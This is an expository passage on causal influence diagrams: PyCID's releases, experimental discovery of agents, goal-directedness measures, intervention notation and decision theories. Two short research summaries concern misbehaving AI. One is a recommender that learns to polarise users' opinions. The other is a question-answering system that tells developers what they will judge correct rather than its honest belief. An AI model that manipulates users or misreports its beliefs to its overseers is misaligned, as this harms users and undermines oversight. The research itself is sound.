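PyCID's developers created the code repository on 20 February 2020 and published the first installable version on 18 March 2021, according to the *pycid* entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid* lists the main changes since then.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2.4 and 0.2.5 | 2021 | Numerical value of information and value of control |
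| 0.2.8 | 2021 | Requires pgmpy 0.1.13, because later versions caused bugs |
| 0.7.0 | 21 December 2021 | Function arguments must match the case of parent names |
| 0.8.0 | Between mid-2022 and early 2023 | Equilibria with random choices for any number of agents |
| 0.8.1 | Between mid-2022 and early 2023 | Faster conversion of diagrams to game trees |
| 0.8.2 | 19 September 2023 | Corrections to type annotations |

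Two of these releases broke existing programs. Until 0.7.0, a function for $U$ had to refer to its parents in lower case, as in `lambda s, d: s * d`, even though the nodes were named $S$ and $D$. Version 0.8.0 removed three methods for finding equilibria without random choices, whose names all began with `get_all_pure`. Users now call `get_ne`, `get_ne_in_sg` or `get_spe` and select the `enumpure` solver.

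The code in the causal games paper predates some of these changes, although the paper came out in 2023. To run its job market program on version 0.8.2, a reader has to capitalise the lower-case arguments and replace the class `MAID` with `MACID`. The paper also describes a method for finding equilibria with random choices that works only for two agents, a limit that version 0.8.0 removed.

Development has since stopped or nearly stopped. GitPedia's *Pycid*, a page generated from the repository's data, still listed 0.8.2 as the latest release in June 2026. The developers have not archived the repository, but an automated check in August 2025 scored it zero for maintenance because there had been no commits or issue activity for 90 days. Ecosyste.ms counted three new issues, no pull requests and 14 unresolved issues in its most recent yearly figures. It also counted 41 downloads in a month.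 Fox and Everitt had made 433 of the 611 commits recorded by 2023, so the project depended heavily on two people.

The package is still labelled "Alpha", a term Python developers use for early-stage software. It requires Python 3.8 or later, but judging by the trouble with pgmpy in 2021, anyone who installs it now may need older versions of its dependencies.

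## Deciding by experiment which variables are decisions

In all the definitions so far, the modeller chooses which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. PyCID, for instance, takes a list of each as input. This choice matters because, as in the Q-learner example, two people can label the same program differently and so disagree about whether it has an incentive to control its surroundings.

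In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed an experiment to identify which variables are decisions. They started from the idea that an agent would act differently if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if customers became more sensitive to it. A rock that blocks a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. In a causal model, a variable is therefore a decision if its mechanism adapts when the consequences of its values change.

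### Mechanised structural causal models

The experiment needs a model with variables for mechanisms, like the mechanised games of Hammond and colleagues, but without labels for decisions and utilities, which the experiment has to identify. A mechanised structural causal model is a structural causal model whose endogenous variables are divided into object-level variables and mechanism variables. As in a mechanised game, each object-level variable $V$ is paired with its own mechanism variable $\tilde V$, which determines how $V$ depends on its object-level parents, and only arrows between mechanism variables can form a cycle.

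A repeated task illustrates the difference between mechanism and object-level interventions. Suppose a mouse enters the same small maze many times and learns only from earlier visits. To intervene on a mechanism, an experimenter changes the maze in the same way on every visit, so that the mouse can adapt. To measure the mouse's mechanism, the experimenter watches many visits after the mouse has stopped learning. An object-level intervention changes something on one later visit, and the mouse cannot anticipate the change. The mechanism and object-level interventions correspond, respectively, to pre-policy and post-policy interventions in a causal game.

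### The mouse on the ice

The maze in the paper is a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so its new position ($X$) matches its choice with probability 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The utility ($U$) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The arrows are $D \to X \to U$.

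If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by moving as intended to where the cheese usually is, or by slipping left on one of the rare occasions when the cheese is there:

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

Choosing left therefore succeeds with probability 0.30. The table shows how this changes with the cheese and the ice.

| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
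|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left. If the mouse can learn of the change, it switches to going left and still succeeds 70% of the time. If the mouse can't learn of it, it keeps going right and succeeds only 30% of the time. The experiment works only if the mouse can learn of the change, because otherwise even a very clever mouse wouldn't adapt, and the experiment couldn't distinguish it from a rock.

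### Three algorithms

Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm finds the mechanised graph. For each pair of variables, it holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the distribution of the other changes. If it does, the algorithm draws an arrow from the variable it changed to the other. For the mouse, this produces the arrows $D \to X \to U$, an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable, and two arrows between mechanisms, $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ and $\tilde U \to \tilde D$. The last two arrows mean that the mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, which do not respond to it.

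The algorithm then has to establish that the mouse is after the cheese and adapts to the ice only for that reason. It does this by marking some of the arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow $\tilde W \to \tilde V$ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. $\tilde V$ can still respond to $\tilde W$ after interventions on mechanisms have made the children of $W$ independent of their parents. This shows that $W$ matters for its own sake and not for what it leads to.
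2. $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ after such interventions have made the children of $V$ independent of their parents. This shows that $V$ adapts because of its consequences.

The arrow from $\tilde U$ passes both tests. $U$ has no children to cut off, so the mouse still responds to the position of the cheese. If the experimenter makes $X$ independent of $D$, the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, so the mouse has no reason to adapt. The arrow from $\tilde X$ fails the first test because the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice once its own position has no effect on whether it gets the cheese.

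The second algorithm uses this graph to label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Every other variable is a chance node. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the maze, $D$ is therefore a decision, $U$ a utility and $X$ a chance node.

The third algorithm works in reverse, converting a labelled diagram into a mechanised graph. It gives each node a mechanism, then determines whether to draw an arrow from $\tilde V$, the mechanism of a node $V$, to the mechanism of a decision $D$. For this it uses the relevance graph's test, applied to all nodes and not just decisions. The arrow is terminal if $V$ is one of the agent's utilities and a directed path runs from $D$ to $V$ without passing through another of that agent's utilities.

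### What the theorems require

The main theorem states that if the system really is a causal game, the first two algorithms recover its diagram with all the right labels. It has five assumptions:

1. Consider a graph of only the decisions and utilities, with an arrow from each decision to every utility of the same agent that it can reach without passing through another of that agent's utilities. In the full game, each connected piece of this graph must represent exactly one agent, with at least one decision and one utility.
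2. Agents learn of every change to a mechanism and respond optimally in every situation they could face.
3. An agent with several equally good decision rules chooses among them by a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents through any deterministic function.

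The definitions also assume that the model's equations have exactly one solution after every intervention, whereas the job market has three families of equilibria.

The fourth assumption is close to a definition. It treats anything that adapts to its own consequences as a decision, so somebody who doubts that, say, natural selection makes decisions can't use the theorem to settle the question. The second assumption is hard to meet in practice, since real animals and programs learn slowly and make mistakes. Kenton and colleagues list weaker conditions under which the algorithms still find a decision but may also label other variables as decisions.

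Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive. In an assistance game, the shared utility connects all the decisions, so the second algorithm assigns them to one agent. The algorithm also misses an agent if its decision has no path to its own utility and it could gain only through another agent's response to its decision rule. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ask a related question, which is when a group counts as a single agent. Their answer depends on whether the group's joint actions look rational and goal-directed.

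A further theorem shows that, given the five assumptions, converting a labelled diagram into a mechanised graph and back always recovers the original. A second theorem covers the round trip that starts from a mechanised graph, which also requires that any mechanism with an incoming arrow from another mechanism has a terminal incoming arrow. Otherwise the labelled diagram loses information, which had already caused trouble in a published safety analysis.

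### A recommender that looked safe

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues used a diagram to argue that the recommendation algorithm would have no incentive to change users' opinions if its reward came from a model of their original preferences. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how the developers obtain the model, which the diagram doesn't show. Developers often fit such models to past clicks, which already reflect the effect of earlier posts on users' opinions.

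In the version of the example where ordinary posts attract the extra click, the algorithm shows ordinary posts when it uses a model of original preferences. But a model fitted to past clicks predicts 1.4 clicks for ordinary posts and 2 for polarising ones, because polarising posts gave past users strong opinions. With that model, the algorithm shows polarising posts, as it did before the redesign.

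Now suppose users become immune to persuasion and the developers refit the model to new data. The prediction for polarising posts falls to 0.4, and the algorithm switches to ordinary posts. Its policy adapts to the way posts change opinions, so by Kenton and colleagues' criterion it was influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. The mechanised graph shows this as a path from the mechanism for changed opinions, through the mechanism for utility, to the policy.

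Kenton and colleagues think the 2021 paper was probably about a safer kind of model. But both kinds fit the same diagram, so the diagram alone can't show that the design is safe. They conclude that the graphical incentive tests are reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision's has an incoming arrow. Anyone who uses the tests on a system with a learned reward should check this condition first.

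### Frozen policies

Suppose an engineer trains a robot mouse in the maze, freezes its policy and then moves the cheese. The robot keeps going right, so by this definition it is not an agent. But if the engineer had moved the cheese before training, the robot would have learned to go left, so the robot and its training process together are an agent. Similarly, a thermostat doesn't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one.

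Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence, and argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This view suits most uses of causal influence diagrams, which are meant to predict what training will produce. It is less useful for finding out whether a finished model pursues goals. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later post in a series on causal incentives, lists both reinforcement learning policies and the characters that language models play among goal-directed agents.

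People pass the test easily because one can tell them that the cheese has moved. A frozen language model is harder to classify, since it can read the same message and may also go left. If the modeller treats the message as an observation, the model has only applied the same decision rule to a new input. If the message is instead treated as the way the model becomes aware of a changed mechanism, the model has adapted. The definition of a mechanised structural causal model doesn't settle which description is right.

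Ryan Carey raised the general problem in a comment on zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), the forum post that announced the paper. The variables in a physical system aren't already labeled as mechanisms or non-mechanisms, and Carey doubted that there is always a correct way to label them. It is unclear, for example, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replied that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers, and suggested looking for a definition of "proper agents" that can adapt without anyone or anything remaking them.

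Everitt addressed how to sort the variables by pointing to an appendix about a program that repeatedly chooses a slot machine and sees the payout. The program's policy in the second round depends on what it chose and won in the first. Removing the first round's choice and payout from the graph and merging each mechanism with its counterpart in the next round produces an arrow from the payout's mechanism to the policy. This is a good answer for reinforcement learning, where the same situation recurs many times, but it doesn't help with decisions that happen only once.

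### Labels that depend on the other variables

The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. In the paper's example, a designer's blueprint determines how a thermometer is made, and the thermometer's readings are correct or incorrect. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller leaves out only correctness.

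This helps with the puzzle about the Q-learner. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar system, in which a critic estimates the reward for each option and an actor uses those estimates to choose. A diagram with the critic as the only agent shows no instrumental control incentive on the state of the world, although the system clearly does try to influence it. The algorithms find two agents. The actor's utility is the estimate for the option it picks, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that estimate. The single-agent incentive tests don't apply to this two-agent diagram. In a coarser diagram with fewer variables, the system is a single agent that affects its reward through the state, so it has the incentive. The experiment therefore rules out the misleading diagram but leaves two acceptable ones with different numbers of agents.

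Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, cite this dependence on variables to argue more broadly that whether something is an agent always depends on prior choices, such as where to draw its boundary and what counts as a meaningful goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing that. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

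### A graded measure

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no test with a score that needs no mechanism variables. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a policy $\pi$ by assuming that it pursues a utility function $\mathcal{U}$ than by assuming that it acts at random:

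$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\mathcal{U}}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Pi_{\mathcal{U}}$ contains the most random policy for each attainable expected utility. It therefore includes policies that pursue the goal poorly as well as those that pursue it perfectly. With a single decision, these policies choose each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks better options.

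In their version of the maze, there is no ice, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can see it. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has $\beta = \log 2$, which also gives a probability of $2/(2 + \tfrac{1}{2}) = 0.8$ that the mouse goes towards the cheese. Its average log-probability is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$, which is 0.19 higher than the $\log \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.69$ for a random guess.

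| What the mouse does | MEG for getting the cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Always goes right, wherever the cheese is | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 |

The last mouse gets the maximum score because always avoiding the cheese is as unlikely to happen by accident as always finding it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such policies a negative score instead.

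A clockwork mouse that always rolls right scores 0 here, because the cheese moves around and the toy ignores it. In Kenton and colleagues' maze, where the cheese is usually on the right and the mouse can't see it, the same toy would score 0.69. If somebody moved the cheese to the left, the toy would still score 0.69, because MEG would count it as perfectly avoiding the cheese. MEG thus counts frozen policies as goal-directed, but it can also count accidents, like the rock in the pipe, which Kenton and colleagues' test was designed to exclude. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that computing MEG after interventions might solve this problem, but leave it to future work.

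If the goal is unknown, one can take the highest score over a class of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a grid with a cliff along the top edge. As they enlarged the target area from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the policy was aiming for it. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36 because the policy kept heading for the nearest target squares, so it appeared to be pursuing a smaller target.

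The choice of variables matters here too. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its own actions count as the goal, so there is little point in measuring whether a language model is directed at producing the text it produces. A system may also pursue something that nobody thought to measure. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a given set of variables provides, and a low score as a lack of such evidence.

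### Whether goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such a score shows only how well a formal model fits and doesn't measure an objective property of the system. For instance, if the maze contains no cheese, nobody can tell a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

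These cases are only a minor problem for MEG. When all policies have the same expected utility, $\Pi_{\mathcal{U}}$ contains only the random policy, so every policy scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. But if 0 means there is no evidence of goal-directedness, it is the right score for a maze in which nothing the mouse does could provide such evidence.

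Their point about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food. If the maze contains nothing else to eat, all three goals get the same score. A researcher could test whether the mouse wants cheese or just food by putting bread on the other side, but that wouldn't show whether it wants cheese now or would accept it tomorrow. Each experiment rules out some goals and leaves others, and the researcher has to think of the goals before testing them.

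Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG treats other agents as part of the environment. For example, two mice chasing the same cheese may each respond to the other's strategy. Causal games can represent this, but solving them requires assumptions about what the mice know of each other, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions clearly.

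*The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to the worry that attributing goals is a matter of interpretation. It notes that MEG makes the interpretation explicit, because each score is relative to a candidate objective. This answers the complaint about hidden assumptions, but it also concedes that MEG can't give a score until someone proposes an objective.

Another response is to look inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard doubted that this would work, because they had trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier could not tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, instead examined a network's activations, the values it computes as it runs. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B text mazes and trained probes to decode what it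 represented from its activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the model's position and the goal, and the model's moves mostly fitted that map.

With such a map, researchers can judge a move by where the model represents the goal, so a model that heads for the wrong square by mistake can still count as pursuing the goal. In one test, Arghal and colleagues also put a useless key in the maze. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. A score based only on reaching the exit would treat those moves as random errors. Arghal and colleagues could see the pattern because they had placed the key and knew to look for it.

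## Policies written as interventions, 2024 to 2026

To measure goal-directedness, MacDermott and colleagues start with an ordinary causal Bayesian network and treat one of its variables as a decision. Two researchers at Google DeepMind had already defined the diagrams themselves in a similar way. According to Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, a causal influence diagram is a causal Bayesian network whose variables the modeller has divided into decision, utility and chance variables. They write the value of a policy $\pi$ as

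$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] = \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid do(D = \pi(\mathrm{pa}_D))\,].$$

This seems to contradict the earlier definitions. A Bayesian network has a distribution for every variable, but in the 2019 definition decisions deliberately have none. Richens and Everitt add that the agent sets the distribution at the decision, so it is not a fixed parameter of the model. It is still unclear what the network contains at $D$ before the agent sets the distribution, and whether it makes any difference.

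The paper's main theorem concerns agents that adapt when their environment changes. Both the change and the agent's new policy replace the distribution of some variable, so the same notation covers both. The theorem assumes that the decision affects no other variable that affects the utility, and that the best policy depends on the environment. For almost all such diagrams, someone who knew the agent's optimal policy after each of a large set of changes could work out the whole causal network upstream of the utility. If the policies are only nearly optimal, the recovered network is approximate.

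The fitness tracker meets these assumptions and shows how policies can reveal causes. Suppose that with probability $q$ someone makes the wearer active, and otherwise leaves them alone. The system knows $q$ but not whether anyone intervened on a given day. After a low step count, it should recommend a low intake if $q$ is small and a high one if $q$ is large. The best recommendation switches at $q = 0.6$ if activity causes the step count, and at $q = 0.375$ if the step count causes activity. The switching point therefore distinguishes the two diagrams, which passive observation could not do.

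### Replacing a distribution or filling a gap

Let $q(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D)$ now stand for whatever distribution the network has at $D$ before the agent chooses. The joint distribution is

$$P_q(v) = q(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D)\prod_{V \neq D} P(v \mid \mathrm{pa}_V).$$

Adopting the policy $\pi$ is a soft intervention on $D$. It removes the factor $q$ and puts $\pi$ in its place:

$$P(v \mid do(D=\pi)) = \pi(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D)\prod_{V \neq D} P(v \mid \mathrm{pa}_V).$$

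The 2019 definition has no $q$ to remove. Multiplying the model's factors by the agent's $\pi$ gives the same right-hand side, so every policy has the same value under both definitions, whatever $q$ was. With several decisions, the same argument applies to each.

Under $do(D = \pi(\mathrm{pa}_D))$, the decision $D$ still varies with its parents, so its information links stay, although the expression is easy to misread as a hard intervention. The expression also treats the policy as a deterministic function, so for a randomised policy one has to read it as replacing the whole distribution at $D$.

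If the modeller specifies only a joint distribution and $q$ never chooses some option, the distribution does not determine what would follow from that option. Suppose the tracker system has always recommended a high intake, and the diagram includes whether the wearer sticks to the diet. Two networks could then have the same joint distribution but give different probabilities that the wearer would stick to a low-calorie diet. The modeller can avoid this by specifying a separate table for each variable, or by having $q$ give every option a positive probability. The problem does not affect Richens and Everitt's theorem, because no chance variable lies between the decision and the utility, and they specify the utility as a function.

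The original distribution can also describe how people actually behave. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026), an agent often takes over from people who are already making decisions, and its policy replaces their rule. In one example, physicians choose between treatments 0 and 1 based partly on the patient's age, which the agent cannot see. Suppose age is scaled from 0 to 1, with patients spread evenly across that range. The physicians give treatment 1 to everyone below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the rest. Patients given treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4, and those given treatment 1 recover if it is below 0.2 (the paper does not specify the difference between these thresholds).

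In the physicians' records, 25% of patients on treatment 1 recover and none on treatment 0 do. But if the agent gave everyone treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with 20% under treatment 1. The physicians' rule for choosing treatments affects the records but not these last two figures, so anyone estimating the model from the records needs to know the rule.

### Seeing a decision, setting it and following a policy

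The notation distinguishes three easily confused quantities. Suppose the tracker system copies the step count, so that $D=1$ after a high count. Its expected utility is its chance of success. Two of the three quantities happen to be equal in the original version, so the table also includes the version in which the wearer is active on 90% of days.

| Quantity | Active on 50% of days | Active on 90% of days |
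|---|---|---|
| Success given that the decision was 1, $\mathbb{E}[U \mid D=1]$ | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| Success if someone sets the decision to 1, $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D=1)]$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Success under the policy as a whole, $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D=\pi)]$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |

As in the PyCID program, the first two rows differ because a recommendation of 1 is evidence of activity only when it depends on the step count. The third row averages over all days, including those on which the system recommends a low intake.

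Only the first quantity depends on how the system previously made its decisions. If it had tossed a fair coin, a recommendation of 1 would be no evidence of activity, and the first figure in the left-hand column would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. An agent that chose its recommendation by comparing figures like those in the first row, without considering the step count, would therefore rely partly on its own past behavior.

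### A node for the policy

Dawid's way of writing a soft intervention, as a hard intervention on a mechanism variable, also works for the choice of policy. If $\Pi$ is the mechanism variable for the decision, the distribution at $D$ is

$$P(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D, \Pi = \pi) = \pi(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D).$$

For the tracker, $\Pi$ has four deterministic values: copy the count, do the opposite, always recommend 1 and always recommend 0. Setting $\Pi$ to "copy" puts the copying rule at $D$ and changes nothing else, so the chance of success is 0.8, as before. The chance is also 0.8 given the observation that the system's rule is "copy". Nothing in the diagram affects $\Pi$, so observing its value and setting it to that value give the same probabilities.

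The soft intervention on $D$ and the hard intervention on $\Pi$ are equivalent only if $\Pi$ has no other outgoing arrows. If something else responds to the agent's rule, setting $\Pi$ changes that too, while replacing the distribution at $D$ does not.

### A predictor of the policy

Newcomb's problem is the best-known example of a world that depends on the agent's decision rule. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, the opaque box is empty.

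Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. The boxes are already full or empty, and taking both adds $1,000 either way, so the theory recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what one should expect after learning that one took it. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

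Suppose an agent's rule is to take both boxes, and someone changes it to taking one. If the change comes after the prediction, it is a soft intervention on $D$. The opaque box is probably empty, and the expected payoff is 1% of $1,000,000, or $10,000. If the change comes before the prediction, it is a hard intervention on $\Pi$, and the expected payoff is $990,000. In this problem, the result of the soft intervention depends on the original distribution at $D$, since an agent that was already going to take one box would still expect $990,000.

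An ordinary causal influence diagram cannot represent a prediction's dependence on the agent's policy, because the prediction would be a chance node whose probability table stays the same whatever policy the agent adopts. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, concede that their diagrams effectively assume causal decision theory for this reason, and that intervention incentives make sense only for agents that reason causally. They suggest that someone might develop another theory of incentives for other agents.

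The assumption lies in the graph more than in the do-operator. In a diagram with one decision, the original distribution $q$ depends only on the decision and its parents, so it cancels when one conditions on both:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid D=d, \mathrm{pa}_D] = \mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D=d), \mathrm{pa}_D]$$

This holds whenever $q$ gives the option a positive probability. The tracker's figures of 0.8 and 0.5 differed only because the calculation left out the step count. An evidential and a causal reasoner who both account for everything they observe therefore agree in every such diagram. They can disagree only if the agent's rule affects, or shares a cause with, something other than its decision, and the diagram cannot represent either case.

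Such problems also arise without imaginary predictors. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes games in which computer programs read each other's source code before they play a prisoner's dilemma. One program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. If a diagram treats CliqueBot's move as a chance node with a fixed probability table, defecting always looks best. But a player that submits a copy of CliqueBot gets mutual cooperation, while CliqueBot defects against any other program.

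### How rival theories use the same graph

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) represent such problems by giving the decision rule its own variable, which can affect the prediction. They point out that their graphs are not influence diagrams, because the decisions have probability distributions. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about how to use those distributions to calculate expected utility.

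They compare six theories on three problems. The second is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and one contains a million dollars if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box on seeing the money. The third is a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with the same source code.

| Theory | What it does with the graph | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical opponent |
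|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Conditions on the decision and the observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Sets the decision, conditions on the observations | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | As causal, in a logical model | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | Conditions on the decision rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
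| Updateless causal | Sets the decision rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | Sets the decision rule in a logical model | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An agent using an "updateless" theory evaluates a whole rule without conditioning on what it sees. With transparent boxes, an agent that can see the million gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. But the predictor anticipates this, so an agent with that rule averages only $11,000, compared with $990,010 for an agent that takes one box whenever it sees the million.

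The prediction has to depend on the rule, not on the decision itself. Otherwise an agent could make every prediction wrong by taking one box only when the million is missing. In a graph, the decision and the prediction would affect each other, which makes a cycle.

The "logical" models come from *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In these models, an intervention sets the output of the agent's decision function wherever it runs, instead of setting one body's action. Against an identical opponent, this changes both players' choices, so cooperating is best. In a physical causal model, changing one player's rule doesn't change the other's, so defecting is still best under updateless causal decision theory.

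The theories also need different data. Evidential calculations can use observations of how similar agents fare. Causal calculations require experiments that assign actions at random, in a way that the predictor could not have foreseen. Updateless causal decision theory requires experiments that assign rules at random. MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment, even in principle, that would reveal the effects of a logical intervention. They think updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute, including for analysing the incentives of machine learning systems.

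A modeller can deal with some of these problems without a new formalism by labelling a different node as the decision. If the rule $\Pi$ is the decision, with arrows to both the prediction and the choice of boxes, the choice becomes a chance node and the optimal rule is to take one box. Against an identical opponent, the modeller could label an even earlier node, the shared source code, as the decision. This is reasonable if developers choose the code for both players, but less so if one player is choosing on its own.

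### The definitions in use in 2026

By 2026, papers used both versions of the definition and several variants. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask whether training can ensure that an AI system honestly reports what it believes. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, study planning in an environment that may have changed. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, modify the structural causal influence model for economic problems such as saving. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, derives the utility nodes of a diagram from a causal graph.

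| Work | At the decision before the agent chooses | Form of a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | A distribution that is not a fixed parameter | Conditional distribution, written as an intervention |
| Friedl and colleagues | No distribution | Conditional distribution |
| Ceriscioli and Mohan | Part of a full joint distribution | Function of the parents |
| Bareinboim and colleagues | A function describing existing behaviour | Function or distribution that replaces it |
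| Benthall and Lujan | No function, but limits on the options | Function that respects the limits |
| Vassend | Nothing specified | Not used |

Everitt and Richens, writing with Friedl and others, return to a decision with no distribution. In their main example, a system answers questions about the weather from a report with three measurements. Its developers see the same report, but neither they nor the system can see whether the sun was shining. An honest system would give its best guess about the sunshine. Another system might give the answer it expects the developers to judge correct. If the developers' judgements are always right during training, both systems do equally well. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system.

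This result would be the same under the 2024 definition, because it compares systems by the policies they adopt, and the original distribution no longer matters once a policy is in place. The result depends more on the assumptions that the paper takes from Richens and Everitt, one of which is that the system's answers do not affect its utility by changing the world. The question-answering system whose prediction of a bankruptcy scares off investors breaks this assumption. Friedl and colleagues note that Ceriscioli and Mohan partly extended the underlying theorem to such cases in 2025.

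Ceriscioli and Mohan define the diagram as a network with a full joint distribution. They credit this definition to the 2021 paper, although the diagrams in that paper have no probabilities. Their example is a delivery rover that has learned to drive in a mild climate and then has to work somewhere else. They prove that, over a finite number of steps, the best attainable value is still piecewise linear and convex in the rover's beliefs about its surroundings and about what has changed. Standard planning algorithms rely on this property. The proof starts from the probabilities of what follows each action, so it doesn't use a distribution over the actions.

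A distribution at the decision would matter if the changes could affect decisions. Ceriscioli and Mohan define a change by how it remaps a variable's existing values, for example by turning half of all tails into heads. Suppose a fault reverses all of the tracker system's recommendations. The success rate falls from 0.8 to 0.2 if the system copies the step count, but rises from 0.2 to 0.8 if it does the opposite. Without a distribution at the decision, the fault has no definite effect. Ceriscioli and Mohan avoid this problem, as do Richens and Everitt, by considering only changes to the environment.

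The measure of goal-directedness needs the original distribution for another reason, to represent the behaviour to be explained. MacDermott and colleagues define a causal influence diagram as a causal Bayesian network without distributions at the decisions. They then add the observed behaviour back as the policy whose goal-directedness they measure.

Benthall and Lujan allow what an agent observes to limit its options, a change that can affect the incentive concepts. For instance, a consumer cannot spend more than their bank balance. They also allow some variables, such as the starting balance, to have no distribution, which lets a modeller attach one model to the end of another. A policy and values for these variables together produce an ordinary structural causal model.

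Limits on an agent's options complicate value of information, which assumes that an information link can be deleted without changing anything else in the model. Suppose a consumer's balance is equally likely to be $50 or $100, and their utility is the amount they spend. If they can see the balance, they spend all of it and average $75. If they can't, the spending limit no longer has its input, and the modeller has to supply a new rule. If the consumer may choose only amounts they can certainly afford, they spend $50, so seeing the balance is worth $25. If the bank instead pays out as much of the requested sum as it can, they ask for $100 and still average $75, so seeing the balance is worth nothing.

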